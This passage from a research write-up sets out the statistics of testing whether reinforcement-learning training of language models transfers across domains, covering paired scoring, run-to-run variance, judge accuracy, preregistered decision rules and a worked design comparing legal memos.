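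Comparing two models question by question makes a difference between them easier to detect, because they tend to miss the same questions. Suppose a base model solves 350 of 500 problems and the trained model solves 375. If we treat the scores as separate measurements, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and could easily be chance. But if the trained model solved 50 problems the base model missed, and missed 25 that the base model solved, then the two models got the same result on the other 425. Using this information reduces the standard error to 1.7 points, which puts the difference almost three standard errors from zero.

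Pairing also makes repeated answers more valuable, since much of the remaining noise comes from the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. For two models near 50%, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Either technique alone lowers this to 8 points, and together they lower it to between 2 and 4. (To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.)

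Freshly generated problems are the easiest way to get a clean test, but many of them may come from the same template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this on GSM-Symbolic, which fills school mathematics problems with new names and numbers. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points on 100 problems from ten templates, because a model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve the rest. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time. Researchers should treat a million problems generated from ten templates as a test with little more than ten questions.

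### Why training runs are the unit

These calculations describe the precision of one trained model's score. A transfer experiment is meant to test a kind of training, and another run of the same training could produce a different model. Testing three runs on 500 problems, with 32 answers per problem, yields 48,000 answers but only three samples of what the training produces.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training method. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per group to have a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 runs per group for an effect of 3.2 points.

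Those runs used imitation, and reinforcement learning may vary less. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs on code had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model and less than 0.5 for a 32B model. *PRIOR* (2026) repeated GRPO training of a 7B vision model from two starting points. The standard deviations were 0.2 and 1.1 points across five benchmarks combined, but reached 3.4 on one benchmark. Random-reward runs can vary far more, as Mao and colleagues found with OLMo-2.

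Whether three runs per group are enough depends on how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 1 point, three runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points. If it is 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, the difference has to be more than 13 points for the same chance of detection. A team can estimate the variation by repeating one configuration before running the others.

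### How many judged comparisons

When a judge compares two replies, an even split means no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate w at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w × (1 − w))) / (w − 0.5) ]²

comparisons. A win rate of 60% needs about 194, and one of 54% needs about 1,220. As calculated earlier, a judge who picks the better reply 70% of the time turns a true win rate of 60% into an observed 54%, so using that judge multiplies the required number by six.

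More accurate graders reduce the number, but hiring several for each pair isn't always the best use of their time. Agreement between the GDPval experts implied that each was right about 82% of the time. With one such expert per pair, a study would need about 480 pairs to detect a true win rate of 60%. With the majority verdict of three, it would need about 280 pairs, but that means about 850 gradings. If new prompts are cheap to write, one grader and more prompts is the better choice. (This assumes that the experts make independent mistakes.)

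Every comparison in these totals needs its own prompt, because ten pairs of replies to the same question about a takeover, like ten problems from one template, are not ten independent samples.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A study with 20 independent tests and no real effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level. Researchers can also choose among checkpoints, prompts and ways to average. They can guard against false positives by writing down the main test, the analysis and the smallest gain that counts before they see any results.

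Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested for transfer in 68 reinforcement-learning runs on atmospheric science problems. Many formulas in the field hold only under certain conditions, and the hard problems fall outside them. The team divided 70 physical mechanisms into two sets, keeping related ones together, then trained on one set and tested on the other. They decided in advance to count a rise of at least 15 points on the hard problems as transfer. Qwen3-8B rose by only 2 to 9 points, missing the threshold in every version of the training, while Qwen3.5-9B reached it in three of five. Without the threshold, the smaller rises could easily have been presented as transfer too.

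In a separate experiment, training Qwen3-8B on 190 atmospheric problems raised its accuracy by 19.3 points on 131 problems from subjects such as hydrology and soil science. Training with random rewards changed scores on the various test sets by between −3.9 and +3.0 points. This is some of the best evidence that learning from correct rewards transfers to neighbouring subjects, although a program graded every answer.

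Ran and colleagues also asked the models whether the standard formula applied to each problem. The score was the share of invalid uses a model flagged minus the share of valid uses it wrongly flagged. On the mechanisms the models learned to solve, training with rewards for correct answers lowered this score by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B. The models got more answers right but became worse at recognising when a formula fails, which matters if the aim is to improve judgement.

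A written plan is more convincing when outsiders can check its date. The plan for *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) was a timestamped file in the project's own records, while the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used a public registry. Under that study's plan, any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only", and the paper applied this rule when a deviation occurred. Written plans also make failures visible. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), only nine of thirteen predictions held exactly as specified.

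### A worked specification

This design tests whether training on mathematics with correct rewards improves legal argument. The numbers are illustrative, and a pilot should check the assumptions behind them.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models of about 4 billion parameters, from families with different pretraining, at least one with open training data |
| Training runs | For each model, ten runs with correct rewards and ten with the same rewards shuffled within each group of answers, in pairs that share a seed and problem order |
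| Mathematics test | 500 new problems from 500 templates, 32 answers each |
| Legal test with a key | 500 new questions on points of law, 32 answers each |
| Main test | 480 unpublished disputes, each with the facts, the relevant law and the other side's argument; the model writes a memo of up to 600 words for its client |
| Main graders | Practising lawyers, one per comparison, who see two memos in random order and plain text |
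| Flaw test | In half of the disputes, the other side's argument has a fatal flaw that the model must find |
| Check on graders | 200 extra pairs with a fatal error inserted into one memo |

The starting models must already converse well, because a base model could win comparisons just by learning to finish its replies. All models get the same prompts and token limits, and the team tests every run at the same final step. For both tests with answer keys, the team plots accuracy against k and reports blank answers and calibration. The legal test with an answer key lies between mathematics and the memos, so it helps show where any transfer stops.

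For each pair of runs, lawyers compare the two models' memos on 48 disputes, so ten pairs cover all 480. Both model families use the same disputes, which makes 960 comparisons, and the analysis has to account for this repetition. With 48 comparisons, a pair's win rate has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone. If differences between training runs add a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over 20 pairs has a standard error of about 1.7 points. This gives the experiment nearly an 80% chance of detecting an observed win rate of 55%, which corresponds to a true win rate of about 58% if the lawyers are as accurate as the GDPval experts.

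The flaw test uses the scoring method of Ran and colleagues. A lawyer who has the answer sheet but doesn't know which model wrote each memo checks whether the memo identifies the flaw or wrongly attacks a sound argument. The score is the share of flaws found minus the share of sound arguments attacked. This test is less precise than the comparisons and may miss a gain smaller than about 13 points, but polished writing alone can't raise the score.

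The extra pairs show whether style affects the lawyers' judgments. The error is in the memo from the correct-reward run in 100 of them, and in the memo from the random-reward run in the other 100. If lawyers miss more errors in one group, the team corrects the win rate with the formula for biased judges. An LLM judge from a third model family can also grade everything, using several prompts and seeing the memos in both orders, but its verdicts don't count towards the decision.

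The team publicly registers this rule before training begins: the win rate is the share of comparisons won by the models trained with correct rewards, and its 95% confidence interval is calculated from the variation across the 20 pairs of runs.

1. In each family, correct rewards must beat random ones by at least 5 points on the mathematics test, with a 95% interval above zero. Otherwise the models learned too little from the verifier for the experiment to test transfer.
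2. The team claims that lawyers prefer the memos if the whole interval for the win rate, after any correction, is above 50% and the average is above 50% in both families.
3. It claims better legal reasoning only if the flaw score is also higher with correct rewards, with a 95% interval above zero.
4. If the whole interval is below 55%, the team reports that any improvement in the memos is too small to matter. An interval from 51% to 54% would meet this condition and the one for a preference, which would mean a real but small effect.
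5. If the interval includes both 50% and 55%, the result is inconclusive.

Setting an upper limit in advance on what counts as negligible transfer lets a team conclude that transfer is negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, along with known positive cases that check whether the test can detect a change. A team that finds no useful transfer should also train each starting model directly on legal memos, to check whether its test can detect an improvement.

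The 40 main runs would take 840 to 1,080 GPU-hours at the speed of Yin and colleagues' runs. The 1,160 comparisons would take almost 390 hours if a lawyer needs 20 minutes for each, and writing 480 disputes could easily take longer.
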